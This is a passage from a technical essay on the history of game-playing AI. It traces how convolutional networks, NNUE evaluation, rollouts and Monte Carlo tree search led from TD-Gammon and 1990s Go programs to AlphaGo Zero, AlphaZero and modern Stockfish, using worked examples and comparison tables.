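where $T$ is the end of the game and the result $z$ replaces the last estimate. All the estimates in between cancel. What remains is the difference between the result and the estimate, the same error that AlphaZero's loss squares. As far as the value function is concerned, AlphaZero's rule is thus one end of the family of methods that Tesauro used, provided the weights stay fixed during a game.

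AlphaZero's policy learning has no counterpart in TD-Gammon, which had no separate policy and looked ahead no more than a move or two, so it could not learn from the outcome of a deep search. Search also affects AlphaZero's value function, because that function learns from the results of games in which both sides searched before every move.

Experts also praised TD-Gammon and AlphaZero for the same strength. Kit Woolsey admired TD-Gammon's judgement in vague positions. The chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler, quoted in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), thinks AlphaZero is at its best when a position has no solution to calculate. He thinks traditional chess programs can play aimlessly in such positions. AlphaZero often gives up pieces for an advantage that appears only much later.

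Programs had also learned from scratch before. Silver and colleagues point out that earlier successes at self-play relied on handcrafted features, and that many also had help such as hand-set piece values or existing programs as opponents. That is true of the strongest versions of TD-Gammon, but Tesauro's first networks and the plain Go network of 1994 began with only the raw board and random weights. AlphaGo Zero started with about as little knowledge of strategy, and was new in how strong it became.

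AlphaGo Zero started with some knowledge of Go, which Silver and colleagues list. It has the complete rules, which it uses to find the legal moves, to work out the position after each move in the search and to score finished games. Its network takes the board as a 19×19 grid, so it does not have to learn which points are neighbours. It also uses the symmetries of Go. The list contains no advice about good play. Earlier Go programs had a rule against filling in their own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, but AlphaGo Zero had to learn for itself that doing so is nearly always a mistake.

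Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero started with the rules and the grid layout of the board. For chess, its input also includes facts that the rules depend on but the board does not show, such as whether a player may still castle and how often a position has occurred. The team also set a maximum length for games. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries of the Go board, so it had only an eighth of the training positions that AlphaGo Zero could derive from each game of Go. It still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, after the same number of training steps, so knowledge of the symmetries was convenient but not necessary.

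## How much of the gain came from deep convolutional networks?

TD-Gammon's network had one hidden layer, while AlphaGo's policy network had 13 layers and the first AlphaGo Zero network had about 40, nearly all of them convolutional. The effect of this difference is easier to isolate than most, because researchers have trained networks of different designs on the same games and compared their play. In Go, the gain was well over 1,000 Elo points, though the number of pattern detectors per layer mattered about as much as the number of layers. The case for deep convolutional networks is weaker in chess, because a much shallower kind of network now wins the main computer championship.

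### What a convolutional layer computes

The input to a convolutional network is a stack of planes, each a grid of numbers the size of the board. In Go, one plane might have a 1 wherever the player has a stone and a 0 elsewhere, and a second plane might do the same for the opponent. A *filter* is a small grid of weights, typically 3×3 for each plane. The layer places the filter over every point of the board in turn and computes

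$$h(i,j) = f\Big(b + \sum_{c}\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1} w_c(u,v)\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Big)$$

Here $x_c(i,j)$ is the number in plane $c$ at point $(i,j)$, $w_c$ are the filter's weights for that plane, and $b$ is a constant. The function $f$ is usually a *rectifier*, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each filter's outputs form a new plane, so a layer with 256 filters produces 256 planes.

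Suppose a filter has a weight of 4 on the player's own stone at the centre, −1 on own stones at the four adjacent points and +1 on enemy stones there, with $b = -6$. For a lone stone with three enemy neighbours and one free point, the sum is $4 + 3 - 6 = 1$. Every other legal arrangement gives zero or less. The new plane marks each of the player's lone stones away from the edge that the opponent could capture with one move. Training has to find such weights only once, because the filter is the same at all 361 points. In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every point, so the network would have to learn the pattern separately at each point.

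Weight sharing suits Go because the rules are the same everywhere and depend on which points are adjacent. The edge of the board is an exception because a stone there has only three neighbours. Two enemy stones are enough to threaten it, but the example filter would miss the threat because points beyond the edge look like empty ones.

A second layer applies filters to the planes that the first one produced, so it can combine a feature such as "this stone is about to be captured" with other features the first layer detected nearby. Each 3×3 layer extends the reach by one point in every direction. After three layers an output depends on a 7×7 area, and after 18 layers an output at one edge of a Go board can depend on a stone at the opposite edge. The main body of AlphaGo Zero's first network had 39 such layers.

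Distant stones can decide a local fight in Go, so a network must be able to relate points that are far apart on the board. Schraudolph and colleagues pointed out in 1994 that the distance at which groups affect each other depends on the stones between them, and that small filters could not handle this. They planned a separate mechanism to work out which groups were connected but had not built it. In a deep network, ordinary convolutional layers can pass information about connections along a chain of stones.

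### Counting the weights

If Schraudolph's plain network had taken the full 19×19 board as input, it would have had 14,520 weights. Its 361 inputs and a constant would each have connected to 40 hidden units, and each hidden unit would have connected to the output.

The layer sizes that Silver and colleagues list for AlphaGo Zero give a very different total. A typical layer has 256 filters, each reading 256 planes:

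$$3 \times 3 \times 256 \times 256 = 589{,}824$$

The network has 38 of these layers, a smaller first layer with 39,168 weights, and output layers with about 355,000. The total is 22.8 million weights, about 1,600 times as many as in the plain network. Without weight sharing it would be far higher, since a single fully connected layer between the same planes would need $(361 \times 256)^2$ weights, or 8.5 billion.

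Sharing weights reduces the number to learn much more than it reduces the arithmetic, because the network still applies every filter at every point. One evaluation by AlphaGo Zero's network takes about 8 billion multiplications, compared with 14,520 for the network with one hidden layer. A program that evaluated positions this slowly could not have run the deep minimax searches of the 1990s.

### What the 1990s had and what they lacked

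Convolution was already available. Kunihiko Fukushima described a convolutional network in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. Schraudolph and colleagues drew on both for their structured Go network. They also made the network treat Black and White alike by representing stones as +1 and −1 and choosing hidden units whose output changes sign with the input. They handled the edges of the board by giving each point its own constant $b$ and using some extra-wide filters. Convolution let them use weights learned on the 9×9 board as a starting point for training on the full board.

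Convolution only partly explains why this network learned so much faster than the plain one. This network also learned from the fate of every point on the board, while the plain one learned from a single score. Schraudolph and colleagues gave that single score as a second reason the plain network learned slowly.

They had mixed results with another piece of built-in knowledge, that a Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected. Enforcing this symmetry helped the network during play but hindered its learning, for reasons they could not explain. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained a five-layer network to predict expert moves and found that building in reflection symmetry raised its accuracy from 34.95% to 36.77%. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found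 a gain of one percentage point in a three-layer network and none in a wider six-layer one. Larger networks seem to learn the symmetry from the games, so building in this kind of knowledge matters most when the network has to be small, as it did in the 1990s.

Depth was the main thing missing. Training works out how each weight affects the error by going backwards through the network, and at each layer it multiplies by the slope of that layer's function $f$. The S-shaped functions common in the 1990s have gentle slopes, at most 1/4 for the one with outputs between 0 and 1. Ten layers of it can shrink the signal to a millionth, unless large weights make up for the loss. Three later techniques reduce the problem:

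- A rectifier has a slope of exactly 1 wherever its output is positive.
- *Batch normalisation* rescales the outputs of each filter to a standard range during training, so that they neither fade nor explode from layer to layer.
- A residual connection adds a block's input $x$ to its output, giving $x + F(x)$. Even if the slope of $F$ is tiny, the signal passes through the $x$ term undiminished.

Rectifiers, batch normalisation and residual connections mattered less than one might expect for training networks of moderate depth. Clark and Storkey found rectifiers only slightly better than an S-shaped function in their networks, which had up to eight layers. Maddison and colleagues trained a 12-layer network with rectifiers but without batch normalisation or residual connections. AlphaGo Zero, with 39 layers in its main body, used all three.

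Computing power was a tighter limit. Clark and Storkey took four days to train their best network on one consumer graphics card. Adding layers or filters almost always improved accuracy, and they stopped enlarging the network only because of the running time. Maddison and colleagues trained on 50 graphics processors at once and still found almost no difference between accuracy on the training positions and on new ones, which suggests that a larger network would have done better.

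At the turn of the century there were enough game records to train a deep convolutional network to predict Go moves, but the hardware was too slow to do it in a reasonable time. In 2001 Schraudolph and colleagues estimated that about 500,000 games by professionals and serious amateurs were available in machine-readable form. Clark and Storkey later used far fewer, 81,000 professional games for one network and 86,000 online games for another.

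### Go networks that play without search

The 2014 networks came before AlphaGo and used no self-play. They learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then played the move they gave the highest probability. Because they did not look ahead, their results show how well a network can choose moves from the current position alone.

Convolution without depth had not been enough for good play. In 2008 Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained a small convolutional network with one hidden layer, which predicted 34.6% of expert moves. Maddison and colleagues report that it could not play Go at any reasonable level. It also relied heavily on knowing the previous moves, and the accuracy of one version fell to 21.8% without them. Clark and Storkey briefly tried networks without convolution, which were harder to train and gave worse results.

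Clark and Storkey's eight-layer networks, which played without search, won about 86% of their games against GNU Go, a conventional program that uses it. Clark and Storkey deliberately left previous moves out of the input because they feared the networks would simply learn to play near the last stone. They estimated the networks' strength at 4 to 5 kyu (lower numbers are better), an amateur rank that usually takes people years of study to reach. NeuroGo, which trained by self-play and used alpha-beta search, eventually reached about 13 kyu on the full board.

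Maddison and colleagues varied the size of the network while keeping the rest of the design fixed. The last column converts their results against GNU Go into Elo points:

| Layers | Filters per layer | Expert moves predicted | Wins against GNU Go | Elo lead over GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% | −581 |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% | +84 |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% | +293 |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% | +501 |
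| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% | +616 |

The smallest and largest networks are about 1,200 rating points apart. Maddison and colleagues attribute the difference to size and depth together, but the table can be used to roughly separate the two. Going from 16 filters to 128 at the same depth gained about 665 points, and going from 3 layers to 12 gained about 530. The highest and lowest ratings are imprecise, because when a score is near 0% or 100%, a few more wins or losses change the rating a lot. Still, the small networks were weaker because they had fewer filters as well as fewer layers.

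The largest network also won 47% of its games against Pachi when Pachi ran 10,000 rollouts per move, visiting about two million positions. According to Maddison and colleagues, many researchers had concluded that a good evaluation function for Go was impossible to represent and learn, because a small tactical change can reverse the value of a position. Thrun had a similar worry about chess. Despite these abrupt changes in value, a large enough network played about as well as a program that did a substantial search.

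But these networks learned by imitating human players. Their success shows that a deep network can hold a great deal of Go knowledge, though not whether it could have learned that knowledge through self-play.

### AlphaGo Zero's comparison of four networks

Silver and colleagues ran a similar test on self-play data. They trained four networks on the last two million games of an earlier AlphaGo Zero run. Two had the older design, with 12 ordinary convolutional layers, and two had the newer residual design. For each design, one version had separate networks for policy and value, as in the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and the other produced both outputs from a single network. Each version then played using AlphaGo Zero's search, with five seconds per move.

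The residual design added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added about 600 more. A lead of 600 points means an expected score of 97%. With the same games and the same search, changing only the network made a difference about as large as the whole range in the table above.

The residual networks had 39 layers in their main body, compared with 12 in the older ones, and more than three times as many weights. The figure for the residual design therefore includes the benefit of a deeper, larger network as well as that of the residual connections. The experiment can't separate the two, although the connections made that depth practical.

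The gain from merging the networks has little to do with convolution. A program with one network instead of two needs about half the computation per position, so it can search more in five seconds. Silver and colleagues think it matters more that the merged network has to represent the board in a way that helps it predict both moves and the winner, which keeps it from fitting the peculiarities of either task. TD-Gammon did not learn a policy, so it could not have benefited in this way.

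The comparison also starts from a high baseline, since even the weakest of the four was a deep convolutional network larger than any that Maddison and colleagues had trained. All four learned from games that a strong program had already played, so the test measures how well each design learns from good data. In its own self-play loop, a weaker network would also generate worse games to learn from, and might fall further behind. However, ratings from games between closely related programs can exaggerate differences in strength, and Silver and colleagues mention this bias for another of their rating lists.

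### Chess: a poorer fit for convolution

Chess suits convolution less well than Go does, for reasons Silver and colleagues give in their first account of AlphaZero. Pawns move only forwards, and their legal moves depend on the rank they stand on. Kingside and queenside castling differ. A queen can cross the whole board in one move, but information in a convolutional network with 3×3 filters moves only one square per layer.

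AlphaZero used the same type of network for chess anyway, and it beat Stockfish. With enough layers, a network can pass information across an 8×8 board, and it can learn where the edges are and treat the ranks differently. The network evidently doesn't have to match the rules perfectly. AlphaZero's results don't show whether chess needed a deep network at all.

Stockfish's developers provided much of the answer in August 2020, when they added a neural network. They kept the alpha-beta search and replaced only the evaluation function. The method, NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), came from computer shogi. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of about 93 Elo points over the handcrafted evaluation in a test of 60,000 games, and about 89 in another with longer games and more processor threads.

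### How NNUE works

The idea is to have a very large first layer that changes little from one position to the next. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes the input as two lists of 41,024 yes-or-no features, one for each king. A feature stands for a combination such as "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on f4". With 64 squares for the king, 10 kinds of other piece and 64 squares for that piece, there are 40,960 combinations, and one spare entry per king square adds the remaining 64. At most 30 features in each list apply at once, because a chess position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

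Each feature $i$ has its own row of 256 weights, $W_i$. The first layer adds up the rows of the features that apply:

$$a = b + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{position}} W_i$$

When a piece moves from one square to another, feature $i$ disappears and feature $j$ takes its place, so the program can get the new sum from the old one:

$$a' = a - W_i + W_j$$

A capture removes one more row. The program recalculates one of the two sums from scratch only when a king moves. Together, the two sums contain 512 numbers, which pass through layers of 32, 32 and finally 1 unit. *Stockfish NNUE*, a page from the Chess Programming Wiki, gives these sizes, which imply about 17,500 weights after the first layer.

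NNUE is small only in the amount of work it does. Its first layer has $41{,}024 \times 256$ or about 10.5 million weights, so the network has almost half as many as AlphaGo Zero's first one:

| Network | Layers of weights | Weights | Operations per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network on a 19×19 Go board | 2 | 14,520 | about 14,500 |
| Largest network of Maddison and colleagues | 12 | 2.3 million | about 630 million |
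| AlphaGo Zero, first version | 39 and output layers | 22.8 million | about 8 billion |
| NNUE, 2020 version | 4 | 10.5 million | about 18,500 after an ordinary move |

The last figure is close to what 1990s networks needed. NeuroChess, with 175 inputs and up to 80 hidden units, multiplied about 14,000 weights for each evaluation. NNUE stores hundreds of times as many weights but does roughly the same amount of arithmetic, and it uses small whole numbers, which modern processors can handle many at a time. Baxter and colleagues had assumed that a neural network would be too slow for a program with deep search. NNUE avoids this problem by reusing most of the calculation from the previous position.

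In a sense NNUE also combines the two approaches of the 1990s. Each of the 256 sums is a linear function of simple features, like KnightCap's evaluation, and a small neural network then combines the sums so that the effect of each can depend on the others. The search resolves captures and other immediate tactics before it calls the network, so the network mostly evaluates quiet positions. This probably makes the function it has to learn much smoother, which may be why four layers are enough.

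### Where NNUE's knowledge comes from

The first NNUE networks for Stockfish learned to predict the evaluations that a search of moderate depth had given to millions of positions. In effect, the network estimated the result of that search without running it, and Stockfish then searched deeper with the better evaluation. NNUE does not learn from the results of its own games as TD-Gammon did.

Later versions of Stockfish were trained on stronger evaluations. For version 14, Stockfish's developers worked with the team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. Version 18 used over 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela, according to Stockfish's release notes. For version 19, released in 2026, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a strong Leela network. Because the shallow network now gets much of its knowledge from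 a deep one, its current strength is not evidence that a shallow network could have found this knowledge alone. The gain of about 90 points in 2020 is better evidence, because it came before the collaboration with Leela.

The shallow network has grown too. In the file *nnue architecture* from a later copy of the source code, the first layer has 3,072 outputs instead of 256, and the layers after it have only 15 and 32. The developers have also gone back to designing inputs. Version 18 added features for which pieces are under threat, and version 19 removed some of those and added features for pairs of pawns. They removed the handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1, according to Stockfish's announcement.

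In competition, the shallow network has the better record. Stockfish beat Leela 57.5–42.5 in the Season 28 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (Chessdom, *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*). In spring 2026 Stockfish won the next final, against another program, Reckless, for its twelfth title in a row (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). The score was 59–41. Leela lost all six finals before that one, with between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100, according to the scores Uri Blass lists in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026).

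These margins are modest, equivalent to 14 to 60 Elo points. Leela runs on graphics processors and Stockfish does not, so we can't tell from the matches which design makes better use of a given amount of computing. The matches do show that a program can play chess at the highest level without using a deep network to evaluate the positions at the end of its search. No comparable program exists for Go, where alpha-beta search never worked well and a program depends much more on how well it evaluates positions.

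### Transformers and chess without search

Deep networks for chess have also been moving away from convolution. In a *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models, each square can use information from every other square within a single layer, and the position determines which squares matter to each other. This suits long-range pieces such as queens and bishops better than a convolutional filter, which reaches only one square further with each layer. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) found that a transformer with a well-chosen representation of the relations between squares outplayed AlphaZero's network with an eighth of the computation.

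Transformers have also reached a much higher level of play without search than the Go networks of 2014 did. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained one with 270 million weights on 10 million games. Stockfish supplied a value for every legal move in these games, about 15 billion values in all. The network predicts the value of each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest predicted value. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the chess server Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but did much worse against other programs. It was also stronger than AlphaZero's network used without search.

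A large enough network can therefore replace a lot of lookahead, even in a game as tactical as chess. But the network could play without search only because it had learned from Stockfish's searches, which produced all 15 billion of those values.

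## How does tree search improve a policy, and how close did the 1990s come to using it?

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned from their own searches because they had no stronger program to learn from, as the chess transformer had in Stockfish. This works because even a weak network usually picks better moves with search than without it. Researchers measured the same effect in backgammon in the mid-1990s, and in 1996 they proposed training a network on the results of such searches.

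### Policy iteration

Policy iteration, which goes back to work by Ronald Howard around 1960, repeats two steps. The first step estimates $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the expected result if a player makes move $a$ in position $s$ and follows the current policy $\pi$ from then on. The second step forms a new policy that always picks the move with the highest estimate:

$$\pi'(s) = \arg\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The new policy is at least as good as the old one. The value of following $\pi$ in $s$ is an average of $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ over the moves that $\pi$ might choose, and an average can't be higher than the largest number in it. So a player who takes the best move in $s$ and then returns to $\pi$ does at least as well as by following $\pi$ throughout. The same reasoning applies at every later position. In a two-player game, this guarantee holds against an opponent whose policy is fixed.

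If a table stores an exact estimate for every position, repeating the two steps leads to a policy that can't be improved further. A neural network's estimates contain errors, so a move may look best only because its estimate is too high.

TD-Gammon's training was already a loose form of policy iteration. TD learning estimated the value of the current policy, and choosing the highest-valued move improved that policy a little. But the program compared moves using only the network's estimates of the positions one move ahead. If those estimates were wrong, only the results of many games could correct them. A deeper search can correct some of these errors immediately, because it reaches later positions in which a capture has happened or the game is over.

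Silver and colleagues describe the search in AlphaGo Zero as a way to both improve and evaluate the policy. The search finds better moves, and the value function then learns from games in which both sides play them.

### Ten simulations, step by step

A small example shows how tree search improves a policy. In a position with three legal moves, A, B and C, the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but their true values are −0.2, +0.3 and 0, so the network prefers the worst move. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that every visit to a move returns its true value, although in a real search the values would change as the tree grew.

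The search follows AlphaZero's rule and visits the move with the highest sum of average value and exploration bonus. An unvisited move has an average value of 0. The constant $c$ is 1 and the visit total includes the position's own visit, so after $n$ simulations the bonus is $P(a)\sqrt{1+n}\,/\,(1+N(a))$.

| Simulation | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum for C | Move visited | Visits so far (A, B, C) |
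|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.224 | 0.424 | 0.141 | B | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.320 | 0.560 | 0.173 | B | 1, 2, 0 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.200 | B | 1, 3, 0 |
| 5 | 0.471 | 0.468 | 0.224 | A | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 0.290 | 0.484 | 0.245 | B | 2, 4, 0 |
| 7 | 0.329 | 0.459 | 0.265 | B | 2, 5, 0 |
| 8 | 0.366 | 0.441 | 0.283 | B | 2, 6, 0 |
| 9 | 0.400 | 0.429 | 0.300 | B | 2, 7, 0 |
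| 10 | 0.432 | 0.419 | 0.316 | A | 3, 7, 0 |

If the program picked its move straight from the network, its expected result would be

$$0.6 \times (-0.2) + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0 = -0.03$$

The visit counts give A, B and C probabilities of 30%, 70% and 0%, and the expected result rises to

$$0.3 \times (-0.2) + 0.7 \times 0.3 = +0.15$$

The network is then trained to output these percentages. If it were instead trained to copy the moves it would have played without search, the target would on average be the 60%, 30% and 10% it already outputs, so it would learn nothing. The search compares A and B directly in the same position, whereas a policy gradient uses only the results of whole games.

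The gain also accumulates when search and training are repeated. If the network learns the target perfectly, a second search of the same position starts from probabilities of 30%, 70% and 0%. Ten more simulations visit A once and B nine times. Playing by the new probabilities gives an expected result of +0.25, and the best possible is +0.30.

Move C shows a weakness of the method. The first search would have tried it only at the 16th or 17th simulation, depending on how the program breaks a tie. After training, its probability and its bonus are both zero, so the search would never try it, even if it led to a forced win. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to prevent this.

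### Rollouts on a supercomputer

Backgammon players had long used rollouts to analyse positions after a game. In January 1994 Gregory Galperin presented a program that used them to choose its moves during a game. The program, described in *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy* (1994), first learned a value function from self-play on a parallel computer. To choose a move, it tried every legal one and played many games to the end from each resulting position, with the learned function choosing the moves for both sides. It then made the move with the highest percentage of wins.

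With rollouts, the program beat the same value function without them 75% of the time. Galperin used very simple linear functions and reported that rollouts gave them a larger margin of victory than a much more complicated function could achieve with orders of magnitude more training. He estimated that the program played about as well as the best humans and programs, or possibly better, but the short paper gives no match results to support this.

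Galperin could not prove that the method had to improve play. A proof would have to assume that the value function was not "coherently flawed", meaning that it did not consistently overlook an important strategy. If both sides in the rollouts overlook the same strategy, playing more games does not reveal it. Galperin also noted that the method was tailored to games with chance.

Tesauro joined Galperin for a larger study, *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (1996). They started with a "base player", which could be any program that chooses moves. For each legal move, they had the base player finish the game many times with different dice rolls, and then they played the move with the best average result. The paper explicitly describes these rollouts as a single step of policy iteration.

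This took a great deal of computing. The leading candidate moves in backgammon often differ by about 0.01 points. The error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of games, so telling these moves apart takes some 10,000 games per move. With about 20 legal moves, one decision would need hundreds of thousands of games. Tesauro and Galperin reduced this to tens of thousands by dropping a move once it was very unlikely to be the best, or so close to the best that the choice hardly mattered. Each game lasted another 25 to 30 moves, so the base player still made about a million decisions for every move of the real game.

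The program ran on 16 to 32 nodes of IBM supercomputers. Because the games were independent, the nodes could play them in parallel with about 90% efficiency. The base players had to be fast, so most of them were linear networks without hidden units, which needed about 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds per decision. Lin-1 had only the raw board as input, and Lin-3 also had a few handcrafted features about the risk of being hit. Lin-2 was Lin-1 with random noise added to weaken it.

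TD-Gammon 2.1, on its basic setting without lookahead, easily beat these players when they didn't use rollouts. Lin-1 lost 0.52 points per game, Lin-2 lost 0.65 and Lin-3 lost 0.32. Lin-2 was about as good as a human beginner without rollouts. With rollouts, the three players' results improved to −0.01, −0.02 and +0.04 points per game. The uncertainty was about 0.02 points, so Lin-1 and Lin-2 had drawn level with TD-Gammon and Lin-3 was probably slightly ahead.

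Tesauro and Galperin also measured how many points each player gave away per decision, on average, in about 800 test positions:

| Base player | Points lost without rollouts | Points lost with rollouts | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 |
| Lin-2 | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 |
| Lin-1 | 0.0400 | 0.0124 | 3.2 |
| Lin-3 | 0.0291 | 0.0075 | 3.9 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 0.0152 | 0.0032 | 4.8 |
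| TD-Gammon 2.1, 80 hidden units | 0.0120 | 0.0018 | 6.6 |

Better base players tended to gain more from rollouts. Even with rollouts, the random player lost 0.131 points per decision, about twice as much as Lin-2 lost without them. Rollouts measure how good a move is if both sides then play like the base player, so they are a poor guide to good play when the base player moves at random. A program that starts from random play therefore needs to repeat the improvement many times.

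The two networks with hidden units were at least 100 times slower than the linear ones, so Tesauro and Galperin stopped their rollouts after 7 or 11 moves and used the network to estimate the value of the resulting position. This saved time and removed much of the luck of the dice. With these shortened rollouts, both networks lost fewer points on the test than the 0.005 to 0.006 per decision that Tesauro and Galperin estimated for the best humans, which would make them superhuman. The figure for TD-Gammon is the least reliable, because the same network had produced the rollouts used as the answer key. The two players took 25 and 65 seconds per move on 32 nodes. With faster settings they took 9 and 18 seconds and still lost fewer points than the estimate for the best humans.

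### The proposal to train on the results

At the end of their 1996 paper, Tesauro and Galperin wrote that they were investigating two ways to train a network on rollouts. The first was to train the value of every position that a candidate move leads to towards its rollout average. They expected this to give the same policy as ordinary TD learning, perhaps more efficiently, because the averages contain less luck than single games. The second was to train the value of the current position towards the value of the best move the rollouts had found. TD learning uses the move that the network chose, so its target reflects the network's mistakes. The rollout target corrects some of those mistakes, and Tesauro and Galperin thought it might lead to a policy closer to perfect play.

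The second idea is close to AlphaGo Zero's training loop because in both, the network learns from a better move than the one it would have chosen. Since TD-Gammon picked its moves by comparing values, improving those values would also have improved its policy. AlphaGo Zero's loop depends on repetition, but the paper does not specify whether the trained network would then generate new rollouts.

Tesauro and Galperin seem not to have published results from either idea. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), a later article about TD-Gammon, describes in its abstract a network that learns solely by playing itself, with lookahead added to the trained program.

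Computing time may have been one reason. At 10 seconds per decision, applying rollouts to every move of TD-Gammon 2.1's 1.5 million training games would have taken the 32-node machine about 26 years. But a smaller experiment on 100,000 positions would have taken only 12 days.

Other researchers carried out parts of the plan. Silver and colleagues describe an earlier method that runs many rollouts for each move, labels the best move as a positive example and the others as negative ones, and trains a policy to tell them apart. The new policy then plays the next rollouts, and the process repeats. A later version also trained a value function on shortened rollouts and achieved the best Tetris results of its time. Both methods used simple rollouts, and the Tetris program used a linear function with handcrafted features. In 2014 Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues trained a deep network on the results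 of MCTS in Atari video games, but the search never used the trained network. AlphaGo Zero combined a deep network and tree search in a repeated process.

### What rollouts lacked for chess and Go

In a game without dice, a base player that always makes the same move in the same position produces the same game every time. Tesauro and Galperin mention that this reduces computation, because each candidate move needs only one game. But a single game is a poor guide to how good the move is. If the base player blunders ten moves later, the result mostly reflects the blunder, and there are no other games to average it with.

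Random moves can supply the missing variety. In 1990, Bruce Abramson proposed judging positions by the average result of random games, and several researchers later applied the idea to Go. But random replies can make a weak move look strong. Suppose move A wins against nine of the opponent's ten replies and loses to the tenth, while move B wins 60% of the time whatever the reply. A wins 90% of the random games, so it is rated above B, even though a competent opponent will choose the tenth reply and win. Playing more random games doesn't correct this error, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same 90%.

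Rémi Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) solved this by storing the first moves of the random games in a tree. For each position in the tree, the program counts visits and records the average score. Once a position has as many visits as the board has points, the program starts to favour the moves that have done best there. It does this for both sides, so in the example the opponent would soon choose the tenth reply more often, and A's average would fall. The tree also grows deepest along the most promising lines, where extra simulations are most useful.

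Earlier Go programs had saved time by permanently discarding moves that scored badly. Coulom thought this dangerous, because a move can score badly until the search finds the strong follow-up that justifies it. His program, Crazy Stone, gave weak-looking moves fewer simulations but never ruled them out.

Coulom also had to decide how to value a position whose moves have different averages. The mean over all simulations is too low because it includes bad moves, while the maximum, the average of the best-looking move, is too high because after a few noisy simulations that move is often just the luckiest. In Coulom's tests on the 9×9 board, the typical error after 128 simulations was 6 points for the mean and 42 points for the maximum. After 262,144 simulations, the maximum was slightly more accurate, with an error of 1.5 points against 1.9. Crazy Stone used a mixture that shifted from the mean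 to the maximum as the number of simulations grew. AlphaZero uses the plain mean, which approaches the value of the best move as the search gives that move a larger share of the visits.

In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvari's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* gave tree search a theoretical basis. Their algorithm, UCT, treats the choice of move in every position of the tree as a "bandit problem", in which a gambler has to find the slot machine that pays best while losing as little as possible on the others. Like AlphaZero, UCT visits the move with the highest sum of average result and exploration bonus, but UCT's bonus doesn't depend on a network. Kocsis and Szepesvari proved that the probability of choosing a wrong move falls to zero as the number of simulations grows, a guarantee that the programs of the time lacked.

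"Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning" (2006) tested UCT on artificial games with randomly generated results. With uniformly random rollouts, the error rate stopped falling while it was still substantial, but UCT went on to find the correct move. For games with $B$ moves per position and a length of $D$, the number of simulations UCT needed grew roughly as $B^{D/2}$, as the work of alpha-beta search does. With eight moves per position and a length of eight, $B^{D/2}$ is about 4,000, while the full game tree contains about 17 million move sequences.

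Crazy Stone won a small online tournament on the 9×9 board against competitors that included NeuroGo. Coulom attributed much of this win to luck, since the tournament had only six rounds. In longer matches, Crazy Stone scored 61% against Indigo, an earlier Monte Carlo program. Against GNU Go, it scored only 25% with four minutes per game and 36% with 16 minutes. It lost mostly through long tactical sequences and won by evaluating the whole board better. Coulom did not think it reasonable to search the full 19×19 board with a single tree, but the strongest Go programs were doing so within a few years.

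Crazy Stone ran on one ordinary PC. Tesauro and Galperin's 32 nodes could together perform about 3 billion arithmetic operations per second, which is probably close to that PC's speed. So Monte Carlo tree search for 9×9 Go was probably feasible in 1996 for anyone with access to a machine like theirs, but researchers lacked the algorithm.

### Exploration without dice

A training loop for chess or Go also needs a way to reach varied positions. To get this variety, the Go programs of the 1990s had to play random moves, good or bad, in the games they trained on. A program with search can examine an unlikely move and reject it without playing it.

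Trudeau and Bowling (2023) argue in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that this only partly solves the problem. Search improves the policy only if the network's values are accurate enough for the positions in the tree. Many of those positions never occur in the training games, so the network has to estimate their values from similar positions that did. AlphaZero starts every game from the opening position and chooses moves at random only near the beginning, so it explores late positions less. More randomness would produce more varied positions but lower the quality of the training games.

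Go-Exploit, Trudeau and Bowling's version of AlphaZero, starts many training games from positions that earlier games or searches had reached. These games are shorter, so the same number of moves gives the value function more results to learn from. In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit learned from fewer positions than standard AlphaZero and beat it in direct matches. AlphaZero's exploration therefore worked, but it was far from the most efficient available.

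### Search compared with a policy gradient

The best controlled test of search in the training loop comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) presented Expert Iteration, which they developed independently of AlphaGo Zero. A tree search, the "expert", finds good moves, and a network, the "apprentice", learns to predict them and then guides the next search.

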